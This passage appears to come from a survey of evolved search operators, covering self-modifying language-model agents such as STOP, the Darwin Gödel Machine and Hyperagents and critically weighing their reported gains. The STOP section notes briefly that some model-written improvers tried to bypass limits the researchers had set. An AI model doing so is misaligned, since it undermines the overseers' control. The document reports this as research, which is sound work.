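Other researchers have used a controller to choose between operators rather than to adjust a rate. In genetic improvement, which evolves changes to existing software, systems traditionally pick at random whether to delete, insert or replace a statement. *Enhancing Software Runtime with Reinforcement Learning-Driven Mutation Operator Selection in Genetic Improvement* (2025) describes four bandit methods for making that choice when the aim is faster code.

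*A2DEPT* (2026) applies a similar idea to algorithms written by a language model. Each program has weights for two kinds of mutation, one that refines details and one that rewrites the whole workflow. Children inherit these weights, and the system raises or lowers them according to how well each kind of mutation works. A large rewrite can make the inherited weights unsuitable, but feedback can correct them within a few iterations because both kinds of mutation can always be selected. Self-adaptive mutation rates are not directly corrected by feedback in this way.

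Wyrwiński and Krawiec (2025), in *Learning Semantics-aware Search Operators for Genetic Programming*, trained a neural network to guide the changes made to programs. The network learns how a program's instructions interact with the data, and steers the search toward programs likely to lead to good solutions, even if their current fitness is low. On formula-finding problems, the method outperformed conventional tree-based GP and a reduced version of itself.

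All the bandit methods above still need a way to credit a mutation whose benefit appears only generations later. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) proposes a controller for language-model mutations that takes later descendants into account. Suppose the best program in a lineage scores 10, a mutation produces a child that scores 8, and a descendant of that child scores 12. A method that scores only the child would penalise the mutation, but this controller can reward it because a descendant beat the lineage's previous best. The experimental design varies only how the controller calculates its reward, and keeps the task, the choice of parents and the rule for storing programs the same. Most experiments on evolving operators have lacked such a control.

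## Operators evolved in advance and then fixed

An operator's delayed benefits also count if its score comes from a complete search. In the nested design introduced earlier, an outer search tests each candidate operator or algorithm by running complete inner searches with it. The outer search then returns the best candidate it found, which stays fixed from then on.

Scoring operators on complete searches avoids the short-sighted selection that happens during a run. In the earlier example, only one in 20 of operator B's children improves on its parent, but that child is 30% fitter. With 20 children per generation, B would produce an improvement in about 32 of 50 generations. If its odds stayed the same, fitness would rise more than 4,000-fold, while operator A and an operator that only copies would end where they started. Comparing final results would therefore strongly favour B.

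### The cost of a score

Suppose the outer search tests 100 candidates in each of 50 generations and runs 20 inner searches per candidate to reduce the effect of luck. It then needs 100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 inner searches before anyone can use the operator. If each inner search executes 26 million instructions, as in the earlier estimate for a small GP run, the total is 2.6 trillion instructions.

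Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, use the term "amortized" for products of offline design that later searches reuse. An evolved operator has to be reused many times to save computation overall. If it halves the computation that each later search needs, it takes 200,000 later searches to save as much as the 100,000 inner searches used. Training on small, quick problems takes less computation, but then the operator has to work on problems unlike those it was trained on.

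### Oltean's evolved algorithms

In *Evolving Evolutionary Algorithms Using Linear Genetic Programming* (2005), Mihai Oltean of Babeş-Bolyai University in Romania evolved whole algorithms this way. Each candidate is a list of 80 steps, each of which selects, recombines or mutates solutions in a population of 40. The list repeats for 100 generations. Oltean wrote the mutation and crossover procedures himself, so only their arrangement evolved. In *On the Evolution of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2004), Tavares, Machado and colleagues instead evolved the functions that translate a genome into a solution.

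Oltean's first training problem was to minimise a weighted sum of five squared numbers. The outer search had 500 candidates and 100 generations, and each score was the average of 500 inner searches, so the experiment needed about 25 million inner searches. He had good reason to average so many because the evolved algorithm's results varied widely. Its final error had a mean of 1.06 and a standard deviation of 1.81, so an average over 20 runs would have a standard error of 0.40, compared with 0.08 for 500 runs.

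He then compared the evolved algorithm with a standard genetic algorithm on ten functions, including the training function. The table gives average errors for five of them.

| Function | Evolved algorithm | Standard, 20 children per generation | Standard, 56 children per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted squares (training) | 1.06 | 13.5 | 1.12 |
| Plain squares | 104 | 733 | 90 |
| Rosenbrock | 2,440 | 114,000 | 2,660 |
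| Rastrigin | 2.65 | 6.16 | 2.32 |
| Ackley | 5.08 | 10.4 | 5.08 |

The evolved algorithm beat the smaller standard version on all ten functions, but it made 56 children per generation while the standard version made only 20. When both tested the same number of solutions, the evolved algorithm did better on three functions, worse on five and equally well on two. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, and all three favoured the standard algorithm. Oltean points out that the standard algorithm's larger population gave it an advantage in this comparison. Still, 25 million inner searches had not produced an algorithm clearly better than the standard one, even on the training function.

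The results were better on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Oltean trained on a single map of 48 cities, evolving 500 candidates for 50 generations and scoring each candidate with 25 inner searches. The total of about 625,000 inner searches took about a day on a 600 MHz computer. When both algorithms tested the same number of solutions, the evolved one found shorter trips than the standard one on all 27 maps, some with more than 600 cities. The standard algorithm's trips were 0.4% to 5.8% longer.

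Another algorithm, which Oltean trained on assigning ten facilities to ten locations, also beat his standard algorithm on all 27 assignment problems. These results show that the evolved algorithms transfer to larger problems of the same kind. However, Oltean concedes that his standard algorithm did very poorly compared with published ones because it did not preserve the best solution found so far. An evolved algorithm can leave a place in the population untouched or keep the better of two solutions, so evolution may mainly have fixed this defect.

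### A second design and better rivals

In 2009, Dioşan and Oltean evolved algorithms from larger building blocks. Each algorithm has 50 steps. Each step makes a child by crossover, mutation or both, then either adds it to the population or uses it to replace the worst solution or its parent. Another setting determines which solutions survive into the next generation. These choices allow about 10⁴⁸ algorithms, including close equivalents of several standard ones.

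The outer search ran 100 candidates for 100 generations and used 100 inner searches to compute each score. It also tried different crossover and mutation rates for every candidate, which made it about 30 times slower. This came to roughly 30 million inner searches for each training problem and took about a week.

Dioşan and Oltean evolved one algorithm for each of ten functions in ten dimensions and compared it on that function with three standard algorithms. All the algorithms tested the same number of solutions, and the standard ones also used tuned rates. The best standard algorithm was generally a steady-state one, which makes one child at a time and replaces the worst solution with the child if the child is better. When solutions were lists of real numbers, the evolved algorithms had better averages than the steady-state algorithm on nine functions. They call nine of the differences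 significant, but only three of their t-tests gave p-values below the usual 5% level.

The evolved algorithms won on all ten functions when solutions were strings of bits, often by a wide margin. This may be partly because the researchers tried mutation rates only in steps of 0.1. A solution had 300 bits, so if the rate applied to each bit, the lowest nonzero rate flipped about 30 bits per child. An evolved algorithm could avoid this damage by making some children through crossover alone.

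The paper also includes a control that Edmonds' experiment lacked. Dioşan and Oltean kept the number of each type of step but put the steps in 50 random orders. They concluded that none could compete with the evolved order, but their published averages do not support this. The random orders' averages are on a similar scale to the evolved algorithms' results after 100 generations, and are better on three of ten functions with real numbers and on seven of ten with bits. The mix of steps may therefore have mattered more than their order.

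Small changes in the task also removed the advantage. The inner searches had lasted 50 generations, and when Dioşan and Oltean ran the real-number algorithms for 100, the evolved ones led the steady-state algorithm on only four functions instead of nine. A nested design lengthens the period over which operators are evaluated, but what an operator would achieve after the inner search ends still doesn't count. With 30 dimensions instead of ten, the evolved algorithms lost on eight functions, and they lost on all ten after the researchers retuned the rates of the steady-state algorithm but not those of the evolved algorithms. The evolved bit-string algorithms did better, winning on seven of ten functions against the retuned steady-state algorithm.

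Dioşan and Oltean see such an outer search as a way to find design rules, such as using both crossover and mutation and trying a steady-state scheme first. They conclude that people should not use it to solve problems directly.

### A selection operator written by a language model

The outer search can need much less computation if a language model proposes candidates that already resemble sensible algorithms. In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 Mini write and recombine selection operators for GP systems that fit formulas to data. They chose selection rather than mutation or crossover because those operators depend on how a system stores its programs. For example, an operator that swaps subtrees can't be used on flat lists of genes.

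The outer search ran for 20 generations of 20 candidates each, and each candidate guided one inner search on each of four training datasets. That makes about 1,600 inner searches, compared with Oltean's 25 million. The best operator, Omni, selects a first parent that does well on a small part of the data. It then looks for a second parent whose errors differ from the first one's, penalizing large formulas more heavily as the run progresses.

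The researchers then fixed Omni and tested it on 116 other datasets from the same benchmark, with 30 runs on each. The searches lasted 100 generations instead of the 30 used in training. The table gives the number of datasets on which Omni was significantly better or worse than some of the hand-designed methods it was compared with. DALex and AutoLex are variants of lexicase selection.

| Rival | Omni better | No significant difference | Omni worse |
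|---|---|---|---|
| DALex | 43 | 60 | 13 |
| AutoLex | 66 | 41 | 9 |
| Tournaments of three | 71 | 36 | 9 |

With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three wins and three losses in each row, so Omni's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. This is much better evidence of transfer than Oltean's, since the rivals were modern and the test covered many datasets. But all the datasets were formula-fitting tasks, and Omni had a flaw on small ones. Zhang and colleagues had trained it on the four datasets with the most input variables. They repaired the flaw before putting the operator into a leading formula-fitting system, which then ranked best among 28 methods. If they found the flaw using the test datasets, those datasets are no longer a clean test of the repaired version.

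People also supplied much of the design. In the prompt, they requested operators that maintain diversity, favour small formulas, combine parents with different strengths and change their behaviour during the run, and Omni does all of this. Without that advice, the best training score fell from 0.86 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect fit. Bloat also reappeared when the team removed both the advice and its other additions, which included limits on code length. Only one of those runs finished, and its best operator had 222 lines instead of about 48.

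### Learning a variation operator without inner searches

Wyrwiński and Krawiec avoided the nested searches. They generated random formulas, cut each into a lower and an upper part, and trained their network to predict which combinations of the lower pieces appeared in the upper part. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. They then used the same network, unchanged, on 97 equations from physics.

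With a population of 100, the learned operator solved 13 of the equations and ordinary GP solved seven. Each method ran only once per equation, and two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. With a population of 1,000, the learned operator solved 19, ordinary GP solved 20, and a version that ignored the network and picked combinations at random solved 22. But the learned operator's solutions were much shorter, averaging about six symbols in the larger populations against 40 for ordinary GP. The network had probably learned something that carried over from random formulas to physical laws, but it did not make large searches succeed more often.

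### What stays fixed

A fixed operator can follow a schedule, as Omni does with its size penalty, but it cannot revise the schedule when a run goes unusually well or badly. Ni and Spector's bandit could adapt during a run because it kept measuring how well different mutation rates worked.

The outer search does not improve either. Dioşan and Oltean's outer search was no better at designing algorithms after 30 million inner searches than it was at the start. An evolved algorithm could replace the outer search, but it would have evolved to minimise functions, not to design algorithms.

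### No free lunch and transfer

The "no free lunch" theorem seems to set a strict limit on transfer. As McDermott (2019) explains in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, it is about the average performance, over all possible scoring functions on a given set of points, of methods that learn about a problem only by testing points and seeing their scores.

Methods that never test the same point twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible functions, as a small example shows. With three points, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. A method that tries A, then B, then C finds a 1 on its first attempt in four of the functions, on its second in two and on its third in one. The remaining function has no 1. Every other order gives the same counts. If the training problems all have a 1 at A, evolution will favour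 methods that start with A, but over all eight functions these methods do no better than the others.

Dioşan and Oltean cite the theorem when they discuss how imperfectly their algorithms transfer to other functions. They tested each of the ten algorithms on the functions it had not been trained on and report that none failed seriously, though none beat the standard methods on every function. The best of the real-number versions beat the steady-state algorithm on six of ten functions. These figures are hard to trust because they list an error of about 19.7 on the Ackley function for the algorithm trained on it, compared with 0.21 in the main test.

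The theorem does not explain such failures. Most of the functions it averages over have no structure, like a list of random numbers, and nobody needs to optimise them. A sharper version of the theorem applies to smaller sets of functions, but only if shuffling the scores among the points always produces another function in the set. McDermott notes that researchers have shown that common problem types, such as the travelling salesman problem, do not meet this condition. One method can therefore be better than another on average across all problems of that type, as Oltean's evolved algorithm may have been.

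McDermott also rejects the common reading that a method must be specialised to a narrow domain to do well. General-purpose methods may already suit the structure that real problems share. Whether an evolved operator transfers to new problems therefore depends on whether those problems share the structure it exploits, which has to be tested by experiment.

Recent experiments on learned optimisers have had mixed results. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which learned methods failed on problems unlike their training set, while classical algorithms remained robust. *Task-free Adaptive Meta Black-box Optimization* (2026) describes an optimiser that keeps adapting while it runs. Training it in advance on related tasks improved its results on nine of 12 problems, including all four whose training tasks were least similar to the final problem.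 The same training worsened its results on some problems whose training tasks included both similar and dissimilar ones.

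## Language-model agents that rewrite their own modifier

A language model can act as a variation operator because it can take a program and an instruction and write a changed version of the program. The instruction is text and the code that calls the model is an ordinary program, so the model can rewrite those too. In the systems below, the scaffold evolves while the model stays fixed. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and code that determine the model's input and what happens to its output.

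### Prompts that mutate prompts

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved two kinds of prompt together. A task prompt is the instruction that the model receives with each question. A mutation prompt tells the model how to reword a task prompt. If P is a task prompt and M a mutation prompt, the new task prompt is

P′ = LLM(M + P)

where + joins the two texts. The mutation prompt can change in the same way:

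M′ = LLM(H + M)

The researchers wrote H, the sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction", and it stays fixed. The top level is therefore still hand-written, as it was in Edmonds' main test.

Each member of the population holds two task prompts and its own mutation prompt, so solutions inherit their operators, as in autoconstruction. The system compares two members on random batches of 100 training questions and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. When it changes a mutation prompt, it immediately applies the new one to that member's task prompt, so selection acts on the mutation prompt through the task prompt it produced.

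With Promptbreeder's best prompt, the model answered 83.9% of a set of school maths problems correctly, compared with 80.2% for a rival method that used a single fixed mutation prompt. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". This doesn't seem to explain how to do maths any better, so the search had probably found a quirk of the model.

Fernando and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Keeping the mutation prompts fixed usually hurt performance, but rewording the task prompts at the start helped most. In one test, the model had to detect hate speech with only "Solve the Problem" as the problem description. The table shows the score as the researchers restored the parts one by one.

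| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Without the three parts below | 68.7% |
| With evolving mutation prompts | 70.4% |
| Also with a varied initial set of mutation prompts | 73.7% |
| Also with reworded task prompts at the start (full system) | 81.6% |

Evolving the operators added about two points, and starting with a variety of hand-written operators added about three. The gain from each part might differ if the parts were added back in another order, but rewording the first task prompts clearly did more here than evolving the mutation prompts.

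### An improver that works on its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) uses a program, called an improver, in place of the mutation prompt. The improver takes a scoring function, a solution and a language model, and returns a solution that should score higher. The first improver, which the researchers wrote by hand, prompts the model for several improved versions of the solution and returns the best one.

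An improver is itself a program, so it can also be the solution to improve. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L the language model, then

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

An improver's score, û, is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Schmidhuber's 1987 hierarchy had a separate population of modifiers at each level, whereas STOP uses the same program to modify both solutions and itself.

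In the main experiment, the solutions were programs that had to find a hidden rule from ten-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of an unknown subset of its bits. Some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, average accuracy on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it fell, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. A third model, Mixtral, also got worse on average. The original improver scored about 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, so a worse start does not explain GPT-3.5's decline.

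Some of GPT-3.5's ideas did little harm to task solutions but damaged the improver. One was to replace text at random with a low probability per line. If each line has a 1% chance of damage, a ten-line solution survives intact 90% of the time, but a 50-line improver survives only 61% of the time. In other runs, STOP selected an improver that returned its input unchanged, and progress stopped. Cloning can stall an evolving population in the same way. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so it cannot return to an earlier version.

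Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, unchanged, on five new tasks, and it beat the original improver on all of them. The score rose from 21% to 75% on the logic puzzle 3-SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. The original improver is a weak baseline, however. A simple hand-written loop that kept improving the best solution until its budget ran out had scored 64% on the parity task, but the transfer test did not include that loop. A small share of the model-written improvers also included attempts to bypass limits set by the researchers.

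### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, and added an archive of earlier versions. Their system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. Because an agent is itself a program, it can modify its own code as well as solve programming tasks.

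The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Starting from this agent, the system repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
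4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks and, if the child can still edit code, on 50 more. In the SWE-bench experiment, the strongest agents got another 140.
5. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight is

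w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The table gives a made-up archive of three agents.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

B is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, even though A scores higher, because A already has four children. C solves far fewer tasks but still has a reasonable chance of being chosen.

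Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate because the system chose its best agent by its score on those 50 tasks, and the top score among many agents is usually partly luck.

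Most of the improvements were sensible but ordinary. Agents learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace specific pieces of text instead of overwriting the whole file. They retried when an attempt changed nothing or changed only test files. They also made several attempts and had a model choose the best one.

In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents performed worse than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A system that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. The archive let the search cross the kind of fitness valley that had trapped the Avida populations in a 2008 study led by Jeff Clune, who is also a senior author of this paper.

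### Fixing the modifier or removing the archive

Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so the modifier never evolved. The second had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. The third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent, as does SICA, another self-editing coding agent from 2025. The last column gives the share of children that could still edit code in the SWE-bench runs.

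| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

With a fixed modifier, the system made 19 of the 30 points of progress on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Letting the modifier evolve added the other 11 and 10 points. Without an archive, the system made almost no progress even with an evolving modifier. A bad change then damages both the current agent and the only modifier available to repair it.

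The evolved modifiers also produced working children more often, which is direct evidence that they were better at changing code. This result does not show how often the children improved, but it measures the operator separately from the final score, which few earlier experiments did.

If both SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks, chance in the answers alone would produce a gap as large as the observed 11 points about 3% of the time. The SWE-bench result also comes from a single run, and a second search could have turned out differently. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed-modifier version scored far lower, at 28%, so the full system's advantage is probably real unless the fixed-modifier version varies much more between runs.

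The fixed modifier was also weak. It was the deliberately simple first agent, which had to overwrite a whole file to change a single line. In the ablation, an evolving modifier beat the one it started from, but a well-designed fixed modifier might have done just as well. PushGP's old operators were a weak baseline for autoconstruction for the same reason.

The versions also differed in cost. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000, while a run with a fixed modifier or without an archive cost about $10,000. Part of the difference arose because the full system produced more working children. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the full system's 41 working children would cost about $14,000, compared with $9,000 for the 26 in each reduced version. The system with the fixed modifier could have run for more than twice as long on the same budget. Its gains tapered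 off early in the run, so the extra time may not have helped much, but the experiment leaves this uncertain.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats an agent's good coding score as a sign that its descendants will also be good. Wang and colleagues at KAUST found that the score predicts this poorly. Their Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) therefore judges an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. According to Ren and colleagues, the name refers to the biologist Huxley's idea of clades, and the clade's performance approximates the ideal Gödel machine.

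Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks, but its four children together solve only 120 of 400. Agent B solves 40 of 100, and its four children together solve 200 of 400. A scores higher than B, but A's clade, meaning A and its children, has solved 34% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 48% for B's. The Huxley–Gödel Machine would be more likely to continue from B.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system chooses a clade by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random and picks the highest draw. The draws vary widely for a clade with few results, so a promising new clade can be chosen even if an older one has a slightly higher observed rate. With more results, the draws settle close to the observed rate.

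This score comes closer to measuring evolvability than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It rewards agents for their lineages' success, as the bacterial experiment with selection among lineages did, and it credits an early change with later gains, as the success-story algorithm does. An agent that rarely produces good children can survive if the few good ones lead to much better descendants.

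Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could simulate the Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the few descendants it has already created and tested. The estimate also mixes the ancestor's contribution with those of later modifiers, so if a grandchild succeeds because of a good change its parent made, the grandparent's estimated value rises too.

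### Making the whole modifier editable

Part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's modifier was fixed. The prompt with o1's instructions for diagnosing failures was hand-written and specific to coding. The design also relied on coding skill being useful for both the task and self-modification. If the task were writing poetry, improving at it would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. At the start, the task agent only passes the question to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can consult earlier agents and their results, and it receives the number of iterations remaining.

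The archive works much as before. The model, the tests, the number of iterations and the choice of parent stay fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists one earlier system with an editable modification procedure, Gödel Agent, which rewrites parts of its own program while running.

The extra freedom made little difference on coding tasks. With the same models and 80 iterations, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but without the hand-written diagnosis prompt.

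The other tasks were further from coding. In paper review, an agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In reward design, it wrote the scoring function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The practice task was to make the robot walk forward, but the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations. For the customised version, the researchers adapted the diagnosis prompt to the new tasks by hand.

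| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Customised Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the full system did significantly better than all the others except the customised version. But with only five pairs of runs, the lowest p-value their test can give is 0.031 if one-sided, or 0.063 if two-sided. The results are therefore barely significant at best, even though some of the gaps are very large.

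The zeros in paper review also make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so its score did not measure how well the model could judge papers. In one case, accepting nearly every paper gave an accuracy of 49%, so fixing the format alone would bring the score to about 0.5. The best hyperagents scored about 0.2 higher than that. The fixed meta agent usually failed to repair the format, which a person could have done in a few minutes.

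The customised version is a much better control, and the lead of the full system, Hyperagents, over it was not significant. In the robot task, though, the customised version often wrote reward functions that made the robot stand as tall as it could, which scores about 0.348. Hyperagents almost always wrote ones that made it jump, which gets the body higher.

### Moving a modifier to a new task

To find out whether the meta agents had really become better at improving things, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a task they had never seen. The new task was to grade solutions to maths problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team chose one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, based on how much its descendants had improved on it:

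G = average of (descendant's score − own score) · 0.6ᵈ

where d is the number of generations between them. The discount gives most weight to the nearest descendants, since later modifiers share the credit for more distant ones. For example, an agent with a score of 0.4, two children at 0.5 and 0.3 and a grandchild at 0.7 gets (0.06 − 0.06 + 0.108)/3, or 0.036.

The researchers then split each chosen hyperagent into its task agent and meta agent. They transferred either one, both or neither, and used the original version of any part they left out. The meta agent stayed frozen while it made 50 new task agents. The table shows how much the best of these improved on the starting agent's test score.

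| Transferred part | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The experiments with Pushpop and AutoDoG did not include this kind of test, which applies an evolved operator to new material without the solution it evolved with. Kumawat and colleagues had transferred evolved mutation rates in this way, but here the operator was a whole program, and it worked on a task that was not used to evolve it. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar transfer, so ordinary self-modification on the earlier tasks was not enough to produce the benefit.

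Much of what the meta agents had acquired was bookkeeping that would help on almost any task. They recorded each generation's score, checked whether results were improving and kept notes on what had worked. In one note from the paper-review runs, a meta agent wrote that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced and that a later change had made the reviewing agent accept 94% of papers. Other code checked whether one answer had become much more common than the rest. Some meta agents also planned around the remaining budget, making large changes early and small ones later.

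The size of the transfer effect is harder to interpret. As in paper review, the starting agent scored zero on grading because its answers had the wrong format, and the original meta agent rarely fixed this in 50 attempts. Once the format was right, the unchanged language model could do much of the grading. The experiment therefore shows that the evolved meta agents diagnosed and repaired a failing agent much more reliably, but they may have improved the quality of grading less. Starting with an agent that already used the correct format would separate these two effects.

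### Where the gains level off

If a better modifier makes a still better modifier, improvement might speed up. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let the transferred hyperagents continue to edit themselves for 200 iterations on the grading task. They reached a median score of 0.640, which was not significantly different from the 0.610 reached by hyperagents that started from scratch. The transferred modifiers had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations while frozen, so four times as many iterations with self-modification added only 0.010.

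The earlier experience thus gave the system a faster start but no clear advantage at the end. Both scores were below the 0.670 of ProofAutoGrader, a grader with a hand-written prompt. When the researchers started from that grader and added a transferred meta agent, the score rose to 0.700. On the complete set of grading problems, which includes those used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

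Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations in all their settings, and they do not claim to have shown that it accelerates. They suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be the cause. An agent that has learned most of what 100 training examples can teach it gains little from a better modifier, much as the Avida populations lost their high mutation rates in an unchanging environment. The scaffold may also be approaching the limit of what the model can do.

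In another experiment, the team let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which was random at first. The average score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the hyperagents' rule and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. None of the differences was significant. The evolved rules grew more complicated over time, and the researchers think this made them fragile.

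### How much comes from the unchanged model

In all these systems, the modifier relies on a language model trained on a great deal of text about programming and search. For STOP, GPT-4 proposed genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and multi-armed bandits, all standard methods. When hyperagents rewrote the procedure for choosing parents, every run soon arrived at a well-known bandit rule that favours options with high scores or few trials. The random programs in Pushpop had to discover reproduction without any such knowledge. A language-model agent can reproduce a competent search method from its training data, so its first improvements are weak evidence that evolution discovered anything.

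The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its Polyglot agent with o3-mini doing the tasks, and its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues then ran the original and evolved agents with other models, which gives a rough idea of how much the model contributes to performance.

| Benchmark and model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
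| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

On Polyglot, switching the original agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its score slightly more than evolution had in 80 iterations. With either Claude model, the evolved scaffold added only about one point, apparently because it made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share. The improvements hardly carry over to other models on Polyglot, although Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that they do.

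On SWE-bench, by contrast, the scaffold mattered a great deal. In the original agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, but in the evolved agent it solved 59.5% of the tasks. Better tools let the newer model use abilities that had gone unused in the original agent. The tasks often require changes to several existing files, which is difficult with a tool that can only overwrite whole files.

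OpenHands, an existing open-source coding agent designed by people, solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 50% for the evolved agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine had started from a much simpler agent and roughly matched a good human design without a person writing the improvements. A search that started from OpenHands would have shown whether the method could improve on such a design.

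It is also hard to compare how much computation these searches use. Running hyperagents for 100 iterations on paper review and robot rewards used about 83.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Self-modification used 33 million of them, and testing used the rest. Zhang and colleagues compare methods by the number of iterations, but an evolved agent can call the model more often within each one, up to a time limit. A modifier that looks better after 50 iterations may therefore have used more computation. Comparing methods at an equal number of tokens would show how much of its lead remains.
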